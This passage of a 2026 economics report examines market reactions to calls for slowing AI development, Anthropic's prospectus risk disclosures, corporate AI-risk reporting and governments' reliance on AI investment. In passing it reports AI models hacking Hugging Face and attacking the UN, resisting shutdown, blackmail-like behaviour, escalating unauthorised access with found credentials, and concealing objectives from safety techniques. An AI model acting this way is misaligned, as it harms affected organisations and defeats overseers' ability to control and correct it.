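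The August pause separates the two readings best. If OpenAI had only wanted to advertise Astra, it could have announced that the model was dangerously capable and carried on training. Instead it gave up two weeks of work on its next products and held back its largest training run without setting a date for it. A smaller sacrifice would have been enough to make the advertisement more believable. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a model that already earns billions, because neither company took one off the market in August.

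## How markets reacted to the call for slower AI development, September 2026

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors in New York could first trade on it on Monday 14 September. By then Altman and Musk had backed the idea of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private and had no daily share price, so nobody could directly see how the call affected their value. Shares in their many listed suppliers, investors and competitors moved in different directions.

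### Closing prices on 14 September

Nvidia's shares fell 3.36 per cent, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion to $5.08 trillion, according to Zheng's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Most other chip companies fell by a larger percentage. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the industry, closed 5.86 per cent lower, as Jeong reported in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (2026).

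Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that morning that Alphabet was up almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta about 1.4 per cent. All three gains had grown by the close, according to Yicai's *美股收跌* (2026). Amazon recovered a little but still ended the day down.

| Group | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
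| Chip companies | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.40%, Broadcom −4.77%, Micron −5.25%, Intel −5.59%, Marvell −7.32% |
| Suppliers to chipmakers | ASML −7.25%, Aixtron −11.24%, Soitec −12.58% |
| Makers of optical parts for data centres | Coherent −12.73%, Corning −13.69% |
| Large investor in OpenAI | SoftBank −10.7% |
| Companies that buy chips for their own data centres | Alphabet +3.08%, Meta +2.73%, Microsoft +2.03%, Amazon −1.25% |
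| Software companies | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |
| Cybersecurity companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta +12% to +14% |

The market as a whole moved much less. The S&P 500 lost 0.5 per cent, and more of its companies rose than fell, as Choe reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The software companies in the table had dropped earlier because investors feared competition from AI, so a slower AI industry would give them more time to adapt. Cybersecurity companies benefited from the worry about AI, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). Bad news about AI safety therefore does not lower the value of every technology company, and some have a financial reason to want the danger taken seriously.

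### Nvidia's fall as an event study

An event study, the method that Griffin and colleagues applied to oil shares, uses this formula in its basic form:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how far a share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α is its average daily return when the market stays level. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of prices before the event. For a rough calculation, α can be zero and β can be 1.8, an assumed figure for a share that swings more than the market. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, can stand for the market. It fell 0.56 per cent, so:

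- Expected return: 1.8 × (−0.56%) = −1.01%
- Abnormal return: −3.36% − (−1.01%) = −2.35%

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before the fall, so the abnormal loss was about $124 billion. The market's decline would explain the other $53 billion.

The estimated abnormal loss depends on the assumed β. It would be $147 billion with a β of 1 and $103 billion with a β of 2.5. The estimate also depends on the index, because Nvidia is part of the Nasdaq. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its fall would account for 0.34 percentage points of the index's 0.56-point fall, and the other companies would have fallen by 0.25 per cent on average. Measured against those companies, with β again at 1.8, Nvidia's abnormal return would be −2.91 per cent, a loss of about $153 billion.

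Nvidia is so large that even a modest percentage fall in its share price can amount to a loss of more than $100 billion. If its abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2 per cent, chance alone would produce a fall of at least 2.35 per cent on roughly one day in eight. That is far too often for the result to be statistically significant. Adding more chip companies strengthens the evidence less than their number suggests, because they all fell on the same date and for overlapping reasons. The same problem weakened the oil study.

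Other news moved AI shares more that summer than the call for slower development did. On 27 August Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 per cent in its 2028 financial year, and its market value rose by $441.5 billion in a day, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September. South Korea's Kospi index, which two chipmakers dominate, fell 3.3 per cent after Amodei's essay. In one week in July it had risen 6.2 per cent on one day and fallen 6.4 and 8.9 per cent on two others, according to Choe's *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* (2026).

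### The other news

Investors had several reasons to sell on 14 September. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel in the morning as the war in the Middle East disrupted supplies, then settled at $105.68. The yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the US central bank would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Higher interest rates hurt companies whose valuations depend on distant profits.

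That could explain part of Nvidia's fall, but not the gains at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, whose shareholders also expect growth. Even with a β of only 1, Alphabet's abnormal return was +3.64 per cent. The gap in returns between chip sellers and chip buyers is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the slowdown call than Nvidia's fall alone.

SoftBank's loss is harder to interpret. Altman had endorsed a slowdown, but he had also told Fortune, in an interview published that Saturday, that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. That delay would postpone a large payout for SoftBank regardless of the pace of AI research. SoftBank's shares are the closest thing to a market price for OpenAI in these figures, but their fall could reflect either announcement or both.

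Nvidia had also been falling before the essay appeared. Its market value was $5.55 trillion on 4 September and fell 8.32 per cent over the next five trading days, ending on 14 September. About $293 billion of the $470 billion loss came before Amodei published the essay. Investors had worried for some time that AI shares had become too expensive.

Some of the earlier decline may still have been a response to safety news. Zheng lists several researchers who had recently spoken out, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. If their warnings had already lowered prices, a calculation for 14 September alone misses that effect. Starting the calculation a week earlier would include it, but would also include the effects of that week's news about oil, inflation and interest rates.

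### Why sellers and buyers of chips parted

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation based on who pays for data centres. If AI keeps improving very fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect revenue from what they already own. Nvidia doesn't have that option because its revenue comes from its customers' spending on data centres. Companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, don't have it either because they depend on constant expansion.

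Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $110 billion on new data centres, so it has to raise $10 billion from outside. If it halved its construction, it would have $45 billion left over, while its suppliers would lose $55 billion of orders. Luria compared cutting construction to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon's cash flow surged because it kept using the warehouses it had. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the news agency Xinhua that slower growth in spending might reduce companies' profits but would probably improve their free cash flow, which would give share prices some support (Liu, *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, 2026).

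If Luria is right, heavy spending on data centres does not by itself give a company reason to fear a slowdown. Companies that had already paid for their data centres gained, while those hoping to equip future ones lost. This supports the view that expected growth creates more financial pressure than money already spent, at least among companies without heavy debts.

The account fits some companies better than others. Shares in Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centres, fell. Its investment in Anthropic does not obviously explain the fall, since Google has also invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, yet Alphabet's shares rose more than those of any other big technology company. By this account, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, should have been among the worst hit, but it lost only 1.2 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge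 worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, disagreed that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing, and the Chinese developer Z.AI had just raised another $5 billion. On this view, investors were wrong to sell chip shares, because other customers would buy the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

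Meta should gain under both accounts, because it builds data centres and also trails the leading developers. Microsoft is a better test because it is a major investor in OpenAI and stands to lose if competitors catch up with OpenAI. Its shares rose, which favours Luria's account, though Microsoft also sells office software and its shares may have risen for the same reason as Adobe's. The accounts differ most over future chip orders, which Luria expected to fall once progress slowed and Ives expected to continue.

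### How likely a slowdown seemed

Luria doubted that any slowdown was under way, because the developers had not announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. He thought that either all of them would slow down or none would. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but did not expect a drastic slowdown, because leading developers had only recently launched large new infrastructure projects. He warned that chip companies could meet investors' expectations only if construction went very well.

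Such doubts make the price change a poor measure of what a real slowdown would cost. A share price reflects both the size of a possible loss and its probability:

abnormal return = change in probability × loss if it happens

If a general slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 40 per cent, an abnormal return of −2.35 per cent means that investors raised the probability of a slowdown by about 6 percentage points. If the loss would be only 20 per cent, they raised it by about 12 points. President Trump may have kept the probability low by playing down the need for government action the same weekend and writing on Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

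As with oil shares, a small fall could mean that investors doubted anyone would act on the danger, not that they dismissed it. Investors were pricing in a reduction in orders. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, said the basic question was whether companies would cut capital spending, or slow its growth, for the sake of safety.

The loss also fell mostly on people other than Amodei. Owners of chip shares lost money because he, as Anthropic's chief executive, had called for restraint. Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power, so weaker demand for chips might even reduce its costs. The size of the market's reaction therefore doesn't measure how much Amodei sacrificed by making the call.

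Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company lost the most money that day, responded at a public event on the Monday. He praised Coxon's courage in raising his concerns, but agreed that people urging a slowdown had complicated motives. He also said that the panic presented a false choice between fast innovation and safety. A week earlier he had predicted that cybersecurity would probably become AI's next big use, with AI defending against AI. That answer to the danger requires more chips, which fits the claim about financial exposure. But Huang had also mocked Amodei's warnings in 2025, so the loss on 14 September cannot have created his opinion.

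### From September to November

The fall was brief. The Nasdaq rose 0.72 per cent over the week, according to TMTPost's *美股收评*, a Chinese market report. On Friday the Philadelphia chip index rose 2.78 per cent and Nvidia gained 1.34 per cent, while Meta lost 2.4 per cent and Microsoft 0.8 per cent. This partly reversed Monday's pattern. Nvidia had done 5.0 percentage points worse than the average of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft on Monday, and did 1.7 points better on Friday.

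By 21 September the Nasdaq was at a record high. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed a surge in Intel, AMD and Arm shares to optimism about Muse, a new AI agent from Meta. This is roughly what Ives had predicted, with another developer's progress supporting demand for chips. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026) reported that AI shares helped the market rise again on 25 September, when Microsoft gained 3.7 per cent after announcing new features for its Copilot assistant. Investors may have decided within days that no slowdown was coming, or that they could make money despite one.

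A firmer conclusion would need many dates, chosen before anyone looked at the prices. It would also need a way to handle days when safety news coincided with other influences on share prices, which happened often in 2026. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and AI shares fell around the world the next day. But Choe attributed that fall to high share prices, doubts about future demand for chips and a powerful new Chinese model, Kimi K3. Nobody yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. A researcher with only a list of incidents and a price chart could easily have attributed the fall to the intrusion.

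The same problem arose on 28 September, when shares fell amid news of the war with Iran and of a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations, according to Dittman's *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (2026). Comparing chip sellers with chip buyers, as above, removes the influence of news that affects both groups equally, but it works only for safety news that makes investors expect less construction. An accident that drove away a cloud company's customers could hurt both groups, and the comparison would then show almost nothing.

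AI shares fell sharply again on 22 October. AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq lost 2.6 per cent and oil reached its highest price since May. The Nasdaq's loss was more than four times its fall on 14 September. By 19 November Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News, about 29 per cent less than at the close on 14 September. That would be a loss of about $1.5 trillion, more than eight times the loss on the Monday after Amodei's essay.

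The $3.6 trillion fall was probably not a delayed response to the warnings, because chip shares were surging a week after the essay, when the call for a slowdown was still fresh. The figure comes from a list of the most valuable companies, which gives no reason for the decline and is weak evidence for a fall of that size. The same article mentions that investors were nervous about volatile markets, a possible AI bubble and public unease about the technology's risks. They still bought shares in Anthropic, which closed that day 17 per cent above their offer price.

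## What Anthropic told investors about danger, October and November 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about three and a half weeks before its shares began trading. More than 90 pages of it describe what could go wrong, from losing key staff to the end of humanity. A developer can usually choose when to discuss danger and with whom, but the prospectus was written for potential investors, who could sue if Anthropic left out anything important.

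### Why investors might get a franker answer

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement or omits a fact that a reasonable investor would have thought important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

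Two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell 801.35 million shares and existing investors another 23.65 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新招股文件* (2026). If buyers paid the eventual price of $83 and the shares then fell to $50 because a hidden danger came to light, the buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $27 billion in all.

But Anthropic also wanted to sell shares, which gave it a reason to say less about danger. Each dollar on the share price was worth about $800 million to the company, so a sentence that made buyers offer $5 less per share would have cost it $4 billion.

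Anthropic had risked much less with its earlier warnings. Before the filing, the online publication The State of AI observed that existential risk had been an unusually easy subject for Anthropic for five years because it helped set the company's products apart. A prospectus is a harder test of the company's willingness to admit danger because officers and directors sign it.

### The warnings

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a columnist wondered in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic's SEC filing does so in one long conditional sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. According to the filing, people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic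 or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards, with the greatest danger arising if someone misuses the systems, turns them into weapons or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

Other passages explain how AI might cause harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". One possible cause is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to control it, or introduce flaws into its successors' training.

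Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This could reduce admissions of danger even without financial pressure, because a company can't report faults it doesn't detect.

Anthropic warned that no single insurer could cover a catastrophe caused by AI, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry could. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so victims would bear most of the uninsured damage.

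Anthropic's caution had also become a political risk. The company had refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. An investor could reasonably conclude that a company sometimes loses business by taking a position on safety.

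### Delay as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new base model, the first large stage of building one, for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). EconoTimes reports neither the date nor the revenue lost, so the cost can only be given a rough upper limit. At the 10 per cent discount rate used for OpenAI's August pause, delaying all of Anthropic's future profits by a month would have cost 0.8 per cent of the company's value, or $7.6 billion at its last private valuation. The real cost was probably far lower, because existing models stayed on sale and a stolen model would also have hurt Anthropic's business.

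The prospectus lists safety measures of this kind as a risk because they may slow the company's progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Disclosing this makes a later delay easier to defend, since anyone who bought shares in the offering had notice that it might happen.

Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the filing keeps to the conditions in Amodei's September essay.

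Mowshowitz also identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, which Anthropic says it must achieve or lose to its rivals. Yet the risk section warns that the same process could carry AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The same process is therefore the source of both the growth that supports the share price and the danger that most worried Amodei in September. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes this as a tension that could worsen once public investors press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors. Anthropic itself gave investors the evidence for that criticism, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide the conflict.

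### Who could make Anthropic release a model

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share. Only classes A and N give their owners a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |
| F (a single share) | A company set up by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters |
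| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can elect and remove a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

After the sale, Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of outstanding shares and Google 13.7 per cent, according to 凤凰网. Amazon's stake could rise to 23.8 per cent if it exchanged all its notes for shares. Neither these partners nor public investors could outvote the founders. The investor Paul Kedrosky says shareholders supply capital without gaining control (Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*).

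Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder who sued because the directors had withheld a profitable model would probably have a weak case. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets, so directors could also cite it to defend releasing a risky model.

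These terms protect Anthropic from outside shareholders better than from its own founders and employees. The founders' special share carries no right to profits, but founders and employees own other shares that gain value as the company grows, and together they can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to defeat directors who held no shares, whereas Anthropic's staff could vote with the founders.

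Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The S-1 does list AI safety among the fields trustees should have expertise in, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise.

On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development, EconoTimes reported. The voting rules make his statement more believable with respect to pressure from new shareholders. They would help less if Anthropic needed to sell more shares to pay for computing power, because it would again have to attract buyers.

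### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a mundane problem. He thinks Anthropic wrote it this way because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

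Remarks by people at Anthropic give his complaint some support. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to The State of AI, he put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade. The same report says he acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. The sentence for investors gives no probability and attributes the concern to unnamed people.

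This is nearly a direct test of whether money affects candour, because the organisation and the evidence were nearly the same and the wording became milder when shares were for sale. But the kind of document also changed. Hubinger could give a personal estimate, whereas a prospectus has to represent a company whose staff disagree, and a lawyer would struggle to substantiate any particular probability of extinction. The milder wording may therefore reflect legal caution more than a wish to reassure investors.

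Anthropic understated how much it would sacrifice for safety, which is harder to explain as advertising, because a company that used safety mainly to advertise would have reason to exaggerate its sacrifices. The understatement makes sense if Anthropic expected investors to pay less for a company that might hold back its products. Ortutay, however, saw the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and noted that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

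Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a different complaint. He argues that the risk section, which runs to 69,800 words or about 30 per cent of the filing, describes harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The section mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of human skills through lack of practice. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", which would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

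Chakravorti compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he created with Oxfam. Some of his examples, such as a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, are weak evidence of what Anthropic left out because they did not involve its models. But he is right on his main point, that the law requires candor in a prospectus in order to protect investors. A company must therefore describe what an accident would cost it, but largely does not have to describe the much larger harm that others might suffer.

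Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires it to publish a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

### Admission or protection from lawsuits

A warning in a prospectus helps protect the company, because investors who have read that a model might cause a disaster will find it harder to claim later that they weren't told of the risk. The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. A company's lawyers might include such a sentence even if its managers thought the idea absurd.

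Statements about things that have already happened tell investors more. US courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by describing as a mere possibility something that had already occurred, so lawyers have a reason to separate the two. Anthropic's filing contains several statements of this kind:

- Its safeguards "are incomplete", and people have already got round them.
- Its most capable models have shown abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons.
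- AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information.

Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Its admissions are still specific, and the one about weapons concerns its most capable models, which it could not dismiss as obsolete.

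The prospectus's disclosures may show less about Anthropic's willingness to admit danger than they seem to, because the law all but required them. The company had already reported unauthorised access by its models in July, and leaving the incidents out would have been reckless. Repeating a public admission also does a company much less harm than making it for the first time. Kedrosky noted that most of what drew attention in the filing had been known for weeks through leaks.

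Legal pressure does not fully explain Anthropic's warning, however. Oil companies once left unburnable carbon out of their regulatory filings altogether, and ExxonMobil defeated a fraud claim partly because the judge thought reasonable investors would not rely on speculative costs decades away. Anthropic could have argued that extinction was too speculative to mention. The rules for a first sale of shares are stricter than those for ExxonMobil's reports, but they did not obviously require this warning.

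In the filing, Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line that Chakravorti quotes. A claimant's lawyer could use an old warning to show that the company knew of a danger and carried on. Anthropic thus confirmed to investors that talking about danger can cost a developer money, which is part of the claim about financial exposure. It had nevertheless continued to warn publicly about AI risks.

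### What the buyers made of it

Investors bought the shares eagerly. Anthropic had advertised a range of $70 to $78 but sold at $83, and the shares opened 34 per cent higher before losing about half of that gain by the close. ABC News called it the biggest IPO ever, but that seems to depend on whether one counts the $26 billion of shares that suppliers and others agreed to buy privately. At $83, the shares that Anthropic and existing investors had planned to sell come to $68 billion, less than the $75.0 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. With the private purchases, the total is about $94 billion.

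Anthropic published the most extreme warnings in its industry and still sold its shares for more than it had asked. This is evidence against the view that admitting danger ruins a company's value. It does not prove that the warnings did not lower the price, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Many buyers had heard the warnings before, and some may have taken them as routine legal language.

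A warning of extinction also gives investors no reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares in particular, since extinction would make government bonds and cash worthless too. A one-year delay to new models would reduce the value of the shares without affecting the value of the bonds.

News about growth did seem to affect what people would pay for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that the company's value fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, which he called disappointing. If investors care this much about the rate of growth, a company could find it easier to warn them that AI might cause human extinction than to tell them that its next model will be late.

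### SpaceX and the 100 largest companies

SpaceX had gone public in June at about the valuation Anthropic reached on its first day of trading. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus and 38 in SpaceX's, which ran to more than 250 pages. That is about 28 per cent of Anthropic's document and at most 15 per cent of SpaceX's.

Two companies with similar sums at stake devoted very different amounts of space to risk, so the size of a valuation can't be the only influence. But the comparison is imperfect, because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and length is a crude measure of candour. A longer risk section doesn't necessarily mean that a company's products are more dangerous. In Mills's comparison of technology companies' filings, Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words on risk, second only to Anthropic, while Meta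 has 15,600.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked at what companies say about AI risks across many more documents, 539 in all, from annual reports, websites and other public sources. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model marked each passage that acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results for every company. The researchers compared these acknowledgements with the judgements of 272 experts on how severe each risk was, which industries were vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it.

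Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points. Of the top 100, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any risk.

The companies that build AI acknowledged the most:

| Role (some companies have several) | Companies in the top 100 | Average number of risks acknowledged | Acknowledged discrimination |
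|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 13 | 8.1 | 85% |
| Providers of chips, cloud services or data | 25 | 4.7 | 48% |
| Developers of specialised AI | 53 | 3.8 | 49% |
| Users of AI in products or services | 96 | 3.0 | 43% |

Developers and chipmakers acknowledged more risks than other companies, although they should have acknowledged the fewest if financial exposure to AI simply kept companies quiet. This may be because they know more about AI and publish more about it. The kinds of risks they acknowledged fit the claim better. Eleven of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Discrimination is a familiar problem that companies can present as fixable, while misalignment implies that a developer may not control what it sells. Regulators have also been asking about discrimination for longer, which could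 explain the difference too.

Across all the risks, companies that the experts judged most responsible for a danger were no more likely to acknowledge it. Severity made no clear difference either. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety, although the experts ranked both among the most severe risks. But companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their own industry was vulnerable to it. The chance of an acknowledgement rose by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on the experts' five-point scale of vulnerability. Companies were readier to discuss harm they might suffer than harm they might cause, which is the pattern Chakravorti objected to in Anthropic's prospectus.

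By this standard Anthropic's filing is unusually frank, because it covers misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. The comparison is not quite fair, since most of the documents in the study were not written for an initial public offering, which carries stricter liability. Saeri and colleagues also collected them in January and February 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the September calls for a slower pace, so companies may have become more open since.

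The study did not measure how much each company would lose from a slowdown, and a public acknowledgement does not show what managers privately believe or whether they have acted on it. Only 13 of the 100 largest companies were general-purpose developers, so one more acknowledgement of misalignment would have raised the share of these developers acknowledging it from 15 to 23 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI were missing because neither had listed shares at the time. A repeat could now include Anthropic.

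## Governments that depend on AI investment, 2025 to 2026

The law made Anthropic liable to investors if it left important dangers out of its prospectus. Presidents and finance ministers face no such liability, and a slowdown in AI could reduce growth and tax revenue and lose them votes. Amodei's September plan depended on governments because only they can make every company slow down together.

### AI's share of US growth

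Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software produced 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth that year. Imports explain much of the difference. A country's output, or GDP, is:

consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

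Suppose a cloud company spends an extra $100 billion on data centres. It pays $70 billion for chips and servers made abroad and $30 billion to American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $70 billion, so US GDP rises by only $30 billion. Counting investment alone would give more than three times the true effect. Subtracting imports can also understate the effect, because part of the price of a foreign-made Nvidia chip is profit for a US company, and trade statistics capture this imperfectly.

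Furman's categories also include ordinary office computers and software. The share of growth that comes from data centres depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. If they add one percentage point, that is 91 per cent of growth in a year when the economy grows by 1.1 per cent, but 25 per cent when it grows by 4 per cent.

Neither economist's figure shows what would have happened without the boom. Furman thought interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI contributed. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) similarly argues that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used for something else. That is more convincing over several years than over several months, because a half-built data centre can't be turned into a hospital, even if its electricians can quickly move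 to another building site.

There is less evidence for 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four Federal Reserve economists, found a sharp rise in data-centre investment but little effect so far on productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. They think a recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. They completed most of the analysis in June. In September Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, was much more optimistic. Goddard (2026), in *Kevin Hassett Expects 4% GDP Growth as Base Case*, reports that he expected growth of around 4 per cent, with a productivity boom as the biggest contributor. Nesterova (2026), in *Kevin Hassett’s 4% Economy Meets the Numbers*, describes him as promising a New York audience an AI-powered boom, and reports that the questions kept returning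 to debt, borrowing costs and wages.

The disagreement between Hassett and the Federal Reserve economists affects how much a slowdown in AI development would hurt the economy. If growth comes mainly from building data centres, it would fall as soon as companies cut their orders. If it comes from people using AI at work, much of it could continue under a pause in training, because existing models would stay on sale. On Hassett's own account, then, the White House should have less to fear from a pause than it would if the Federal Reserve economists are right.

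Forecasts of a bust's effects also vary. The consultancy Capital Economics expects that a retreat in AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession if demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reported that many people believe a significant contraction could cripple growth. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices would reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

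### Savings, taxes and government shareholdings

Share prices spread the dependence well beyond the technology industry. Gita Gopinath, who had recently left as the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the stock market has increased the savings and spending of higher-income Americans in particular. A government could therefore face weaker consumer spending after a crash even if no data centres closed.

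A halt to AI chip purchases could at first increase the tax the US government collects from the biggest spenders, while reducing what it collects from shareholders who sell at a profit. Since 2025 US companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. A company that earns $50 billion before this deduction and buys $40 billion of chips pays the 21 per cent federal tax on $10 billion, or $2.1 billion. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would pay $8.8 billion in the first year. In the longer run, officials may hope that faster growth from AI will ease the national debt. Brookings' working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) examines that possibility.

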